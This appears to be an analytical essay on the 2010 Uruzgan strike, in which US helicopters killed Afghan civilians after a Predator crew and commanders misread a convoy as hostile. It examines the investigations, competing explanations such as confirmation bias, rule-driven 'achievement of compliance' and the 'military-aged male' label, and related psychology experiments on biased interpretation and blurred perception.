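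Benton demanded to speak to Lieutenant Colonel Brian Petit, who commanded the Kandahar post and was still asleep. Benton didn't directly order a strike, but Petit had no doubt that he wanted one. Benton told McHale that he hadn't wanted to wait until the enemy was "on top of our guys", and that the vehicles were on an empty road with no villages nearby. Keeping a strike away from houses was consistent with the Tactical Directive. But the reason for hurrying was mistaken, because the vehicles weren't getting closer to the troops.

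When the investigators asked Benton how he knew the vehicles were approaching, he said that so much time had passed since the call that woke him that "in my head they have gotten closer". He hadn't consulted a map. An investigator pointed out that an icon on the Predator video showed the direction of travel, and Benton admitted he had missed it. His night operations chief had also believed the vehicles were closer at the end than at the start. A member of McHale's team told the chief he found it hard to stay in his seat, because the vehicles had started about 5.5 kilometres from the troops and were 15 kilometres away when the helicopters hit them.

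Published figures differ, especially for the distance at the time of the strike:

| When | Distance | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 04:54, first sighting | About 5.5 km | McHale's team, quoted by Geographical Imaginations |
| 06:17, prayer stop | 6 to 7 km | Geographical Imaginations |
| About 07:20 | 11 km | The Predator pilot's estimate of six nautical miles |
| Soon after 08:00 | 12.8 km | The straight line measured at Kandahar |
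| 08:46, strike | About 15 km | McHale's team, quoted by Geographical Imaginations |
| 08:46, strike | 12 km | Gregory, and one passage in Holder |
| 08:46, strike | 21 km | Another passage in Holder |
| 08:46, strike | 11 km (seven miles) | Los Angeles Times |

The figures may differ partly because some measure to different places, or by road instead of in a straight line. The investigators' 15 kilometres has the best support, because they had the tracked route. All the figures put the vehicles much further from the soldiers at the strike than when the AC-130 first saw them. The Week describes the convoy as "closing in" on the soldiers before the prayer stop, but even then it was no closer than at the first sighting.

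### The plan to stop the vehicles

Petit told McHale that Benton's call had left him in "near panic". He calmed down when his staff told him how far away the vehicles were. After Cowan gave his advice, a major from another special operations unit at Kandahar, whose staff had been watching the same video, called to offer Apache attack helicopters. The helicopters could force the vehicles to stop, ideally without firing, so that troops could search them and question the passengers.

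The Fires Officer, who arranged air support, preferred to keep following the vehicles to see where they went and whom they met. He no longer thought they were manoeuvring for an attack. But Petit feared that they might reach a walled compound, where he couldn't stop them, and he chose to use the Apaches. Benton's call may have made Petit less willing to wait, but it didn't persuade him to attack. Stopping the vehicles would have shown who was in them, and there was time to do it while they were far from Khod.

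Nobody told the ground force commander about the plan. The staff had felt they had time because of the distance. According to Gregory, the battle captain and the Fires Officer thought the Kiowas were still away refuelling, and that their job was to support the troops if fighting broke out at Khod, not to attack the vehicles. The Fires Officer also told McHale that Kandahar normally gave a ground commander plenty of freedom, and assumed that the commander had a good idea of what was going on.

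Contacting the commander would have been awkward. The Fires Officer believed the troops had switched off their satellite radio to save its batteries. Kandahar would have had to send a chat message to the Predator crew in Nevada. The crew's pilot would then have radioed the JTAC, who would have asked the commander to turn on his satellite phone. But a message could have reached the commander this way, since the pilot had relayed several messages from Kandahar to the JTAC earlier that morning.

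### Why the commander stopped waiting

The ground force commander had planned to let the vehicles come close before attacking. While staff in Kandahar were discussing how to stop them, he concluded that the enemy was surrounding him. At 07:44 the JTAC told the Predator pilot about an intercepted message calling on all Taliban fighters to start moving and come together. Two groups were talking, and the JTAC suspected that one of them was in the vehicles. At the time the vehicles had broken down, and a man seemed to be under the pickup working on its suspension.

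Other reports added to the commander's fears. His men told him that women and children were leaving their villages for open ground, which he took as a sign that an attack was coming. He could hear gunfire further south, where Afghan guards at a checkpoint were fighting insurgents. At about 08:06, the JTAC passed on "special intelligence" that the northern group was trying to join another force coming up from the south. Geographical Imaginations couldn't trace the source of this intelligence. The JTAC was also worried that bad weather would keep the Chinooks from collecting them, and that encirclement would block their other way out, to the south.

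The commander had good reason to fear an attack, but none of these reports identified the people in the vehicles. The evidence he had about the vehicles suggested that they were not part of one, because they were still driving west. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the official findings were that he believed insurgents in the vehicles were carrying out a flanking manoeuvre to reinforce others in the area.

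The ground force commander thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. The Fires Officer estimated 35 to 45 minutes, the lieutenant leading the Kiowas a couple of hours or more, and another Kiowa pilot about three hours. The straight-line distance, as measured at Kandahar, was 12.8 kilometres, so even on a direct route the vehicles would have had to average 38 kilometres an hour to arrive in 20 minutes. They had rarely exceeded 16 kilometres an hour on those tracks, although they had sped up before the breakdown.

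The commander insisted that he reported his decision to Kandahar between 08:20 and 08:30. McHale's team couldn't check this because the written records they had been given of his reports stopped before 07:00. The battle captain was equally insistent that he would have stopped the strike if the commander had told him about it. According to Gregory, the JTAC's log apparently shows that the lawyer contacted the JTAC at 08:29 to confirm that there were no women or children on the target, which is hard to reconcile with Cowan's concern about children. Either the commander sent his report and someone at Kandahar failed to act on it, or he didn't send it and both sides were making plans for the same vehicles without telling each other.

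### How a precaution became an emergency

The commander made his precautionary request for helicopters by asking Kandahar to declare an "AirTIC". When an ordinary TIC (troops in contact) was declared in Afghanistan at the time, aircraft arrived in about eight to ten minutes on average. Special Forces used "AirTIC" when they wanted aircraft nearby in case a fight started. It wasn't part of official doctrine, and McHale called it an improper declaration that could put other troops at risk by tying up aircraft.

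"AirTIC" was soon shortened to "TIC". According to Geographical Imaginations, the regional headquarters authorised the Kiowas at 05:41 to support "a TIC", and "AirTIC" doesn't appear in its duty officer's log. At 06:01 the helicopter unit also logged a request for aircraft to cover a TIC. The Kiowa crews had just come on duty, expecting a routine patrol, and heard at their intelligence briefing that the ground force had declared a TIC. One pilot said they "got freaked" and scrambled. Another, who had worked with the Special Forces team before, thought its 12 men were "about to get rolled".

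It's reasonable for aircrews not to question a troops-in-contact call, since soldiers under fire can't wait while someone checks. But this made the mistake unlikely to be caught once the call had gone out. The Night Battle Captain's staff blamed the same call for the unwanted F-15s, because any aircrew that hears of troops in contact wants to help.

One of the Kiowa crew later said that he had at first expected a firefight, then came to see the situation as more like an enemy force manoeuvring on the troops' position. He was no longer mistaken about the shooting, but he still thought the vehicles belonged to the enemy.

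### The helicopter crews' last look

The ground force commander had wanted helicopters partly because, he told McHale, their crews could identify people much more easily than someone dropping a bomb from 15,000 feet. But he also wanted to surprise the people in the vehicles, so the JTAC kept the Kiowas to the south, out of earshot. The Kiowas left to refuel at 07:30, and from 08:10 they waited on the ground at Firebase Tinsley with their rotors turning.

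The helicopter crews had no access to the Predator's video. Until they reached the vehicles, they relied on briefings and the radio, and their map was covered with bomb hotspots and insurgent positions. The JTAC had told them that the commander intended to destroy the vehicles and everyone with them. One pilot had also misunderstood the radio traffic about the F-15s. He thought the jets had already been cleared to attack but had pulled away because of low cloud and the Predator's altitude. Geographical Imaginations suggests that this may have strengthened his belief that the target was legitimate.

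The JTAC called the Kiowas forward at about 08:40 and cleared them to attack at 08:43, and they fired at 08:46. The Predator crew guided them to the three vehicles, and in daylight the Kiowa crews could check that these were the ones being described. Gregory doesn't mention them separately checking who was inside, and it isn't clear whether they did. Even a careful look might not have helped much while the vehicles were moving, because the women and children were inside the SUVs.

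The crews knew roughly how far the vehicles were from Khod. When the lieutenant told McHale's team that the drive would have taken at least a couple of hours, a team member asked him, "so what is 'imminent threat' again?" The lieutenant could have asked the JTAC the same question before firing. But he had flown out to rescue troops he thought were in danger, and it was up to the ground force commander to decide whether the vehicles threatened them.

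Cowan and the Kiowa crews were both new to the target, but the Predator crew and the JTAC had already told them that the vehicles were probably hostile. The battle captain asked Cowan whether an attack was justified, while the JTAC asked the Kiowa crews to carry one out.

The strike surprised almost everyone else. The Predator pilot said it had come sooner than his crew expected. One of the screeners learned from the chat that the Kiowas had clearance and privately messaged the mission intelligence coordinator to ask whether he was sure and when they would arrive. The coordinator replied that he didn't know, and at that moment the first vehicle blew up. The staff at Kandahar were still working on the plan to stop the vehicles when they looked up and saw the explosion on the screen.

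According to Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015), a blog post that reproduces another writer's account, the third missile narrowly missed the middle SUV and blew out its rear window as the passengers scrambled out. By the same account, the Kiowas fired rockets at people getting away from the vehicles, as was routine, but all the rockets missed.

The Predator crew had been looking forward to chasing any survivors, and the sensor operator had predicted that they would "run like hell all over the place". Instead, according to Holder, the survivors surrendered immediately and stayed near the vehicles. At 08:52 the sensor operator said this was weird. Women were waving their brightly coloured scarves at the helicopters, and the Kiowa crews stopped firing when they saw the colours.

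After their missiles drove the survivors into the open, the Kiowa crews could see passengers who had been hidden inside the SUVs and who were not behaving like fighters. If the Apaches had made the vehicles stop, a helicopter crew could have had much the same view before anyone fired.

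## What did the investigations blame, and what do other explanations add?

The first report of women in the wreckage came within six minutes of the strike. But according to the Los Angeles Times, two command posts in Afghanistan, one run by Special Forces and the other by conventional troops, waited 12 hours to report probable civilian deaths, although the rules required them to report at once. The McHale investigation began the next day. McHale, the deputy commander for support of the US forces in Afghanistan, criticised his own service's command posts as well as the Air Force crew in Nevada.

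### What McHale found

Holder notes that McHale's team opened almost every interview by asking what the witness thought the rules of engagement meant. Lawyers were present for some witnesses. A lawyer from Creech represented the Air Force's interests when McHale first interviewed the Predator's side by telephone, and a military defence lawyer accompanied the ground force commander to his second interview, on 5 March.

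U.S. Forces Afghanistan published the main findings on 29 May 2010, along with the steps General McChrystal had taken in response. The table pairs each finding with the step that addressed it most directly and adds two points about language from the full report.

| Subject | What McHale found | What McChrystal ordered or requested |
|---|---|---|
| Predator crew | "Inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting; they "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force | An Air Force investigation of the crew, and new guidance on using remotely piloted aircraft |
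| Command posts | They failed to analyse the situation properly | A mobile team to evaluate and train command posts in the field |
| Ground force commander | He was patient, but unclear about who was in the vehicles, where they were and where they were going | Harder counterinsurgency exercises and case studies before deployment |
| Rules and language | Crews misused "PID", and "military-aged male" presumed hostility | Intensive training in identifying and engaging combatants, and standard terminology |
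| Casualty reporting | A delay of 12 hours | Retraining for the units McHale had identified |

McHale criticised the Predator crew most harshly. He wrote that they had "deprived the ground commander of vital information", and that they and the command posts had wasted the time the commander gained by waiting. The best evidence for this is that the crew never passed on the screeners' judgement that the vehicles were leaving. According to Holder, McHale believed the screeners' assessments could have prevented the strike if they had reached the JTAC.

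But the crew did not start the mistake. The JTAC had called the vehicles "bad" 15 minutes before the Predator began tracking them. The crew added detail to his belief and withheld a good reason to question it. According to the Los Angeles Times, McHale found that the crew's inaccurate reports led the commander to believe that insurgents in the vehicles were rushing to reinforce the village. The newspaper also reports a finding that the crew led him to think the vehicles held only armed insurgents. That finding goes too far, because the pilot twice told the JTAC about two possible children.

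McHale was gentler with the JTAC, whom he called "the most mature voice on the radio". Holder finds this revealing because the JTAC changed the question from whether children were present to whether they were old enough to fight.

McHale's case against the command posts was stronger. A major would normally have run the night watch at Kandahar, but he was away helping to plan Operation Moshtarak, a large offensive in Helmand province. According to Geographical Imaginations, the captain who replaced him had received little training, and his commanding officer rated him "barely adequate". The captain acknowledged reports from Khod with "Roger, copy" and looked at the video occasionally, which McHale called "a pretty passive kind of watching". Most of the others on the night shift were also much less experienced than their daytime counterparts. One investigator said he would have found the arrangements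 easier to accept if even one senior officer had been awake at 06:00, just before the search of the village began.

The ground force commander said that on his previous tour, the battle captain would ask him to phone in, tell him what headquarters was tracking, and suggest what he should concentrate on. This time he felt that his team was operating by itself. McHale agreed that the lack of support had left the commander with too much to do. But the commander admitted that his team had never integrated its systems with Kandahar's.

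The change of shift at 07:35 supports McHale's point about experience. The day captain had commanded a Special Forces team and had been training for the job since September. Within about an hour of his arrival, he had sent for a lawyer and the staff had agreed on a plan to stop the vehicles instead of destroying them. He was watching the same video as the night captain, but he hadn't spent the night in front of the screen, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from experience and how much from being fresh. He had a better idea than the night staff of what the vehicles were doing, but he too thought the people in them were probably hostile.

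In a passage of the findings that appears in the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, McHale wrote that the command posts failed to give the commander evidence "that the vehicles were not a hostile threat". This reverses the burden of proof in the rules of engagement, which required the commander to be reasonably certain that the vehicles were a legitimate target and did not require anyone to prove that they were harmless. The wording may just be loose drafting, but the people watching the convoy had made the same reversal all morning.

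The official summary of McHale's findings does not contain the phrase "confirmation bias", so it is not evidence that he made that diagnosis. He wrote that the crew ignored or downplayed information. Confirmation bias is one possible reason, but people can also play down information because they want to attack or because they think attacking is safer for their own side.

### Reprimands, but no breach of the rules

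McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including senior battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior ones. A memorandum of reprimand can go into an officer's official record after he has had a chance to respond, and the Los Angeles Times says a reprimand usually ends an officer's career. The admonishments stayed in the junior officers' local files.

McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, though he thought the strike violated the intent of McChrystal's Tactical Directive. Those conclusions are compatible because the directive called for more restraint than the rules required. It is harder to reconcile the legal finding with the finding that the commander had no clear understanding of who was in the vehicles or which way they were going, since he had to be reasonably certain that they were a legitimate target. Both findings can hold only if he was entitled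 to rely on what other people told him. The accuracy of the crew's reports would then matter a great deal, which may help explain why McHale criticized the crew so harshly.

*US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians* (Reid, 2010) described the report's release as part of an American effort to counter growing anger over civilian deaths. McChrystal had briefed President Hamid Karzai on the findings earlier that week. The US command therefore had a political reason to show that it was punishing people for mistakes. This motive doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a reason to check them against the transcript.

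### The Air Force defends its pilot

In a cautious statement on 2 June, the US Air Force (2010) stressed that McHale had found problems among ground forces and operations centres as well as in its own crew's support. It quoted its chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, as acknowledging that "mistakes were made". It also pointed out that the Predator had not fired, but McHale had blamed the crew for what they told the people who ordered and carried out the attack.

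The Air Force inquiry that McChrystal had requested was less critical of the pilot. According to Geographical Imaginations, an officer named Otto found that the pilot only had to report the convoy's position and direction. He concluded that the pilot "acted responsibly by not identifying flanking or evading", because the commander could use his own experience, local knowledge and intelligence to judge what the movement meant.

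This defence doesn't fit the pilot, because he went beyond reporting positions and directions. He reported "definite tactical movement" within minutes of finding the first vehicle, and radioed "potential use of human shields" after a few seconds of jostling in the back of a truck. He was willing to interpret what he saw when it suggested an enemy, but when his analysts thought the vehicles were leaving, he kept their interpretation from the JTAC.

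McHale, an Army general, faulted an Air Force crew, and an Air Force officer answered that the judgement belonged to an Army commander. Loyalty to their own services may have influenced both men, but McHale also criticised the Army's command posts, which suggests that he was not simply trying to blame someone else.

An image analyst at Hurlburt Field made a more serious complaint, which Otto's argument about positions and directions does not address. The analyst told McHale's team that the Predator crew were quick to disregard the screeners, and that the crew's "desire to engage targets" got in the way of their assessments. The analyst had a grievance, since the crew had just dismissed the screeners' work, but the transcript supports the complaint. At 05:51, as the vehicles struggled across the river, the pilot said he hoped the people in them would drown. The mission intelligence coordinator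 hoped they would get out to dry off "and show us all their weapons". Around 07:17 the sensor operator was still calling the convoy a "sweet" target.

The crew also hoped to fire. They had one missile left after using the other earlier in the flight, and at 08:18 the JTAC raised the possibility of a "clean-up shot" after the helicopters attacked. The crew thought they were watching Taliban on the way to kill Americans, and that belief would be enough to make them want to fire. None of this shows that they would have wanted to kill people they knew were civilians. But wanting to fire gave them a second reason to dislike any report that might stop the attack.

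### Judging with the outcome known

Everyone who judged the crew knew the outcome of the strike. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee, which psychologists call hindsight bias. McHale's officers had the whole route on a map and knew who the passengers were. A defender of the crew could say that this knowledge made certain details stand out, when at the time they were a few ambiguous shapes among many reports of a Taliban attack.

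The objection is partly fair. None of the watchers identified a woman before the strike, so the crew hardly deserve special blame for missing the women. But before anyone knew the outcome, several people had reached better conclusions than the crew. The primary screener thought the vehicles were leaving, the Fires Officer thought they were just travelling, and Cowan, the lawyer, saw no hostile intent. So it was possible to doubt that an attack was coming without the benefit of hindsight. Recognising that the passengers were civilians was harder, and none of the three is on record as having done so before the strike.

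Hindsight also seems to have influenced the witnesses. The major who commanded the AC-130 told McHale that the vehicles had not been "an obvious direct threat". Geographical Imaginations finds no such reluctance in the radio transcript, and the Predator pilot told investigators that the AC-130's crew had been looking to attack before they ran low on fuel. The pilot's explanations also date from after the strike and deserve the same suspicion.

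The public knows about this crew's reasoning only because the strike killed civilians. If another crew reasoned the same way and the dead turned out to be fighters, nobody would order an inquiry, and the crew would remember the strike as a success. The sensor operator's story about bodies with gear that nobody had seen beforehand was one such memory. Holder argues that states should also release records of operations in which nothing appeared to go wrong. Without those records, outsiders can't tell whether the Uruzgan crew reasoned worse than other crews or was just unluckier.

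### Working to get "enough to engage"

Holder argues that the crew and the JTAC settled on a strike early and then worked together to make it permissible, a process he calls the achievement of compliance. For that they needed weapons in the vehicles, movements they could describe as tactical, and passengers who were military-aged males, which meant dealing with the reports of children. In his view, people who need a fact to satisfy a rule have an incentive to see it, and have little reason to ask about anything the rule doesn't mention, such as where the travellers were going. He does not accuse anyone of knowingly describing civilians as fighters.

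He relies heavily on the JTAC's remark at 04:55 about working on getting "enough to engage", but other parts of the transcript also support him. In the conversation at the river, the sensor operator thought the commander would have to wait until the people in the vehicles opened fire. He said this "essentially puts any possible civilian casualties on the enemy". He was thinking about who would be responsible for civilian deaths, not about how to find out whether civilians were present. About half an hour later, when the screeners reported an adolescent, the mission intelligence coordinator said that anyone who picks up a weapon is a combatant, although nobody had reported that this adolescent had one.

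At the river, the sensor operator mentioned "proportionality and distinction", two of the main principles of international humanitarian law, so Holder makes a small mistake when he says the transcript does not appear to contain a single reference to that law. The mistake does little harm to his argument, because the sensor operator thought these principles were for the ground force commander to assess, and the pilot said he was not so worried about them from the crew's standpoint.

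Holder's explanation differs from confirmation bias in starting with a goal instead of a belief. Both would lead people to welcome signs of a rifle and resist signs of a child, so most of the transcript fits either one. The minutes after the strike are more useful, because the sensor operator had predicted that survivors would run in all directions and found it weird when they stayed by the vehicles and surrendered. Someone who had only been assembling a case would have had less reason to be surprised, so he seems to have really expected Taliban fighters. Holder agrees, describing the personnel as absolutely convinced that the passengers were hostile. His explanation is therefore compatible with confirmation bias, and adds a reason why they never tested their belief.

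Holder also criticises the investigators for treating all this work as unremarkable. This criticism is partly unfair. McHale's team pressed several witnesses hard about what made the threat imminent, and one of his legal advisers reminded Colonel Benton that the Tactical Directive made distance matter. The published findings also fault the commander's understanding of who was in the vehicles. But Holder is right that no published finding criticises the JTAC for deciding first and looking for grounds afterwards.

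If he is right, McChrystal's order for intensive training in the rules looks less reassuring, because people who know the rules well may also be good at satisfying them. Cowan is an obvious counterexample, since he knew the rules and used them to argue against a strike. But he had come to the operations centre to judge whether there was enough evidence, and nobody had asked him to find more.

Holder admits that he can't safely generalise from one operation, but he points out that researchers have found people using rules in a similar way in courts, police patrols and halfway houses.

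### How the story grew

In *Under Afghan Skies*, Gregory (2020) complained that much of what he had read about drone warfare was "long on theory but short on substance", and he builds his own explanation from the details of who told what to whom. He argues that the Predator crew and the JTAC together built what he calls an imaginative geography, a picture of the landscape in which the Taliban were about to attack. Other people added to this picture. When an interpreter at Khod translated a warning from the Afghan partners, such as the one about the headlights, the Special Forces team's second-in-command would repeat it over the team's radio. He told McHale that the impression of vehicles "coming for us" kept building.

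The JTAC first suggested at 05:24 that a Taliban leader was present, and this guess later influenced support for a strike. Three hours later, in Bagram, Colonel Benton favoured a strike partly because he thought there was a wanted man in the vehicles, though he later admitted he had no direct knowledge of one. It is unclear whether the ground force commander still believed it. He told McHale he had discounted the idea, but the JTAC told McHale that the commander remained convinced.

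This explains how people in several places could all grow more confident without anyone learning anything new about the passengers, which confirmation bias in a single mind can't explain. Each person who heard the story had some reason to believe it, since it seemed to come from somebody with a better view, more local knowledge or secret intelligence.

Part of the failure can be explained without biased judgement, and a more open-minded crew in Nevada could not have prevented it. According to Geographical Imaginations, a real troops-in-contact call would have started a drill at Kandahar, with staff bringing up the plans and maps, clearing the main satellite channel for the commander and preparing to send whatever help he needed. But he had asked only for a precautionary AirTIC, so the warning light in the operations centre stayed off and no drill began. The helicopter crews thought it was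 an emergency, while the people who might have advised the commander carried on as normal.

By 08:30, however, people at both Hurlburt Field and Kandahar had rejected important parts of the story. Gregory's explanation works best as an account of how the commander heard the case for an attack from many sources but never heard the case against it.

### Why these men looked like fighters

Confirmation bias can explain how a belief survives, but not why people first held it. Geographical Imaginations quotes Jamie Allinson, a scholar who has written on drones and who looks for the answer in the label "military-aged male". Allinson calls the logic behind the label necropolitical, meaning that it sorts people into those whose lives deserve protection and those whom others may kill. Under this logic, men given the label pose "a lethal threat to be met with equally lethal violence". On this view,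 the category is racialised, and the watchers needed no evidence of what a particular Afghan man had done to treat him as dangerous.

Much in the record is consistent with cultural bias. In his remark about "man dresses", the pilot treated ordinary Afghan clothing as a way of hiding rifles, and Holder calls the exchange overtly racist. The sensor operator took a prayer that devout Muslims say every morning as something the Taliban do. When McHale asked about the adolescent, the JTAC and the commander said that Afghan teenagers were not like American ones. Gregory observes that witnesses chose to emphasise the cultural differences that made Afghans look hostile.

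McHale came close to part of this argument when he wrote that the label "implies that all adult males are combatants" and led to poor judgement in identifying targets. Senior Special Forces officers who read his draft objected to his recommendation to ban the term, but he kept it and McChrystal agreed. The journalist Nick Turse reported in 2013 that both the term and the mindset persisted.

The label can't have started the mistake, because the JTAC had condemned the vehicles at 04:55 and the crew did not begin using it until 05:34. The assumption behind the label may already have been there, but the intercepted radio talk gave the JTAC a separate reason for suspicion. At least one generalisation about Afghans also counted in the passengers' favour, when Cowan said that everybody in the country had a weapon. Testing Allinson's argument properly would require a similar transcript of an American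 crew watching men of another nationality, and none is public.

Even so, the label "military-aged male" (MAM) helps to explain how the crew could treat a man on the screen as a fighter without a reason to think he was one. It also left out the most helpful fact, that most of the passengers were Hazaras and had good reason to fear the Taliban themselves.

### The pilot's idea of caution

At 05:34, when the AC-130 ran short of fuel, its commander told the JTAC to stay safe and promised to try to send another aircraft the next night. "All right, so it's us," the Predator pilot told his crew, whose aircraft was now the only one watching over the troops at Khod.

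When he later called flanking "the most conservative call", he was describing a choice about which mistake to risk, which need not involve misreading the evidence. Suppose p is the probability that the vehicles are hostile, M is the harm of ignoring a real attack, and W is the harm of attacking civilians. Someone who wants to minimise expected harm should attack if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, or equivalently if p is greater than W ÷ (W + M). If he counts a missed attack as four times worse than a wrongful one, he should attack whenever p is above 20 per cent, even if he thinks the vehicles are probably harmless.

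One remark in the transcript suggests that the pilot was making a choice of this kind. At 07:22 he told his crew that he didn't know where the vehicles were going. If confirmation bias were the whole explanation, he should have been sure by then that they were flanking.

But his defence has serious weaknesses. The rules required reasonable certainty about the target, so soldiers could not attack on a 20 per cent chance, however much they feared for their friends. The calculation also leaves out the option of continuing to watch. The vehicles were about 11 kilometres away and the Predator was following them, so waiting would have added little to the danger at Khod. The pilot's own decision was about what to report, and he could have told the JTAC that the screeners thought the vehicles were leaving and that he wasn't sure. The troops would have been just as safe, so fear for them was a good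 reason to warn of a possible attack but didn't justify withholding that evidence.

The poor video is enough to explain other mistakes, such as the screeners' failure to spot the women. The officer in charge of their shift at Hurlburt Field doubled the number of people at every position, but extra analysts could not widen the camera's view or sharpen the picture. However, the poor video does not explain why the crew were so much quicker to accept that a blurred shape was a rifle than that it was a child.

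These explanations often apply to different people at the same moment. In the argument over flanking, the mission intelligence coordinator dismissed the screener's point without answering it, which looks like confirmation bias. The pilot was unsure and chose what he thought was the safer interpretation. Whatever their motives, the word "flanking" helped keep the threat imminent under the rules, as Holder argues.

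Colonel Benton's mistake is harder to attribute to caution or to the rules. Either might have made him want a strike, but neither required him to think the vehicles were getting closer to Khod. He assumed this because he already believed an attack was coming.

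## Why can longer watching make a wrong belief firmer?

Colonel Benton could have corrected his mistake by looking at a map. The Predator crew's mistake is harder to explain, because they watched the vehicles for more than three and a half hours, and every new look gave them another chance to discover it. Psychologists have studied several reasons people miss such chances. People may look only for things that would fit their theory, or interpret unclear evidence as support for it. A poor first view may also keep them from recognising what a better one shows. All three can preserve a wrong belief, but selective looking and biased interpretation can also strengthen it, because they produce what seems to be new evidence.

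### Looking for what would fit

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To work out the rule, they proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) uses this game as the starting point for its analysis.

Most people soon guessed something like "numbers that go up by two". They tried sets that fit their guess, such as 6, 8, 10, heard yes each time, and often became quite confident. The rule was only that the numbers had to increase. Any set that goes up by two also increases, so more tests of this kind could never have shown them that their guess was too narrow. To find out, they had to try a set such as 2, 4, 7, which should have failed if they were right.

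Wason thought his subjects were seeking confirmation, but Klayman and Ha argued that they were using a positive test strategy, which means testing cases where they expected to find what they were looking for. This strategy can expose a mistake. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" and tried 1, 3, 5 would have learned at once that he was wrong, while trying sets that didn't go up by two would not have revealed the mistake. Whether the strategy works depends on how the guess relates to the truth, which the guesser doesn't know. Klayman and Ha considered it a good default when people know little about the problem or have a lot to think about.

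The search for weapons at Uruzgan was a positive test, which was sensible because fighters usually carry weapons. Positive testing can't explain why the crew then decided that the men were hiding their rifles, because it concerns where people look, not how they interpret the result. It better explains why the crew made so little effort to find out whether the passengers might be a travelling party.

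Positive tests also mislead when the answer would be yes whether or not the belief is true. The economists Rabin and Schrag reviewed the psychological research in *First Impressions Matter* (1999) and concluded that people don't fully appreciate how little they learn from such tests. The dawn prayer misled the Predator crew in this way, because civilians would have prayed too.

In 1980 Ryan Tweney and his colleagues ran a variation on Wason's game. They kept the same rule, but instead of answering yes or no, they told people that each set was either a "DAX" or a "MED". According to Klayman and Ha, people tried to prove themselves wrong even less often than in the original game, yet they did much better. They now had two rules to discover, and by looking for examples of each they came across the sets that showed where their first guess had failed. The Predator crew may have been hampered by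 having a name and a description for only one kind of convoy.

### Reading unclear evidence as support

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published an experiment in which people with opposite opinions read the same evidence. As Rabin and Schrag describe it, they gave 151 undergraduates a questionnaire about capital punishment and later recruited 48 of them. Half supported the death penalty and believed that it deterred crime, and the other half opposed it and doubted that it did. The students then read studies of deterrence and criticisms of them, and rated how much the reading had changed their views on a scale from −8 to +8. Supporters reported becoming more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents reported becoming less favourable.

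Mixed evidence might reasonably leave both sides' views unchanged, but it shouldn't convince each side that it was right all along. Lord and his colleagues thought that people accept findings that support their views at face value and are overly critical of findings that don't. The way the crew treated evidence of weapons and children closely fits that description.

The experiment has weaknesses. The students judged for themselves how much their views had changed, and Rabin and Schrag mention a later study with more mixed results. They also credit the economist Jeff Ely with another explanation, that supporters of the death penalty may generally read evidence differently from opponents, so the two groups would have moved further apart whatever they believed at the start.

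John Darley and Paget Gross avoided Ely's problem in 1983 by supplying the first impression themselves. They asked 70 undergraduates to assess the schoolwork of a nine-year-old girl. Some read that her parents were graduates in white-collar jobs and watched a film of her playing in a prosperous neighbourhood. Others read that her parents had blue-collar jobs and no education beyond high school, and watched a film of her playing in a poor neighbourhood. Half of each group estimated her reading level straight away. The rest first watched a second film, the same for everyone, in which she answered questions with mixed success.

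| What the students had seen | Poor background | Prosperous background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 3.90 | 4.29 | 0.39 |
| Background and the second film | 3.71 | 4.67 | 0.96 |

The figures are school grades, so 3.90 means nearly fourth-grade level. The second film contained direct evidence of the girl's ability, which should have made her background matter less, but the gap between the groups more than doubled. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the situation of a drone crew who hear on the radio that a convoy is hostile and then watch hours of unclear video.

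It can be reasonable to interpret evidence in the light of what one already believes. Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher who reads an unclear exam answer generously because the student usually does well. But the teacher goes wrong if he then cites the good mark as fresh proof that the student is clever, because the mark came partly from his own opinion. Similarly, a crew might have good grounds for thinking that a blurred shape in a suspected fighter's hands is probably a rifle, but they can't then use the rifle to show that he is a fighter. The Predator crew stopped making this distinction once they took it as settled that the group was armed.

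### What a blurred first view does

Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter studied a simpler kind of error in 1964. *Object Recognition's Garden Path* (Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment. Bruner and Potter projected eight colour slides onto a screen, starting each at one of three degrees of blur and bringing it gradually into focus over 13, 35 or 122 seconds. They always stopped a little short of full focus, and the viewers then reported what they saw.

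About 90 people took part. According to Rabin and Schrag, fewer than a quarter of those who started with a severely blurred picture eventually identified it, compared with over half of those who started with a slightly blurred one. By the end, the picture was equally sharp for everyone. The difference came from how blurred it was at the start, so the result doesn't mean that extra viewing time is harmful in itself.

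Bruner and Potter also showed some people a picture that sharpened from extreme to moderate blur, and others a picture that blurred from moderate to extreme. Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff (2005), in *Object identification in preschool children and adults*, report that those who watched it sharpen did far worse. *Perception as hypothesis testing* (1978) cites two other studies, from 1951 and 1966, in which an early blurred view also delayed recognition.

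Bruner and Potter proposed that people make a guess from the blurred picture and keep it until something obviously contradicts it. Rohrlich and colleagues doubt this. They showed 40 students line drawings at up to five levels of blur, from most to least blurred, for 15 seconds each. The students had a 44 per cent chance of getting the next picture right after a wrong guess, and a 43 per cent chance after making no guess. If holding on to a wrong guess hindered recognition, the students who hadn't made one should have done better, though some of them may have had a guess they didn't write down.

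Rohrlich and colleagues think the viewer goes wrong earlier, by grouping the parts of the picture incorrectly. Students often mistook a drawing of two suitcases for a camera, presumably because they saw the smaller case as the lens. In an older experiment, people saw a black puppy and the shadow beneath it as one object and guessed that it was a bull, a hog or a grand piano. A viewer who has made that mistake can reject one guess after another without getting closer to recognizing the puppy.

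The effect was also persistent. In another of their experiments, 20 students looked at other pictures between one version of a drawing and the next, and the early blur still interfered after gaps of up to 105 seconds. Joan Snodgrass and Elliot Hirshman had found in 1991, using fragmented pictures, that telling people whether each guess was right made no significant difference. If infrared video works in the same way, an observer who first mistakes a man's bundle for a rifle may go on seeing a rifle, even after a colleague objects.

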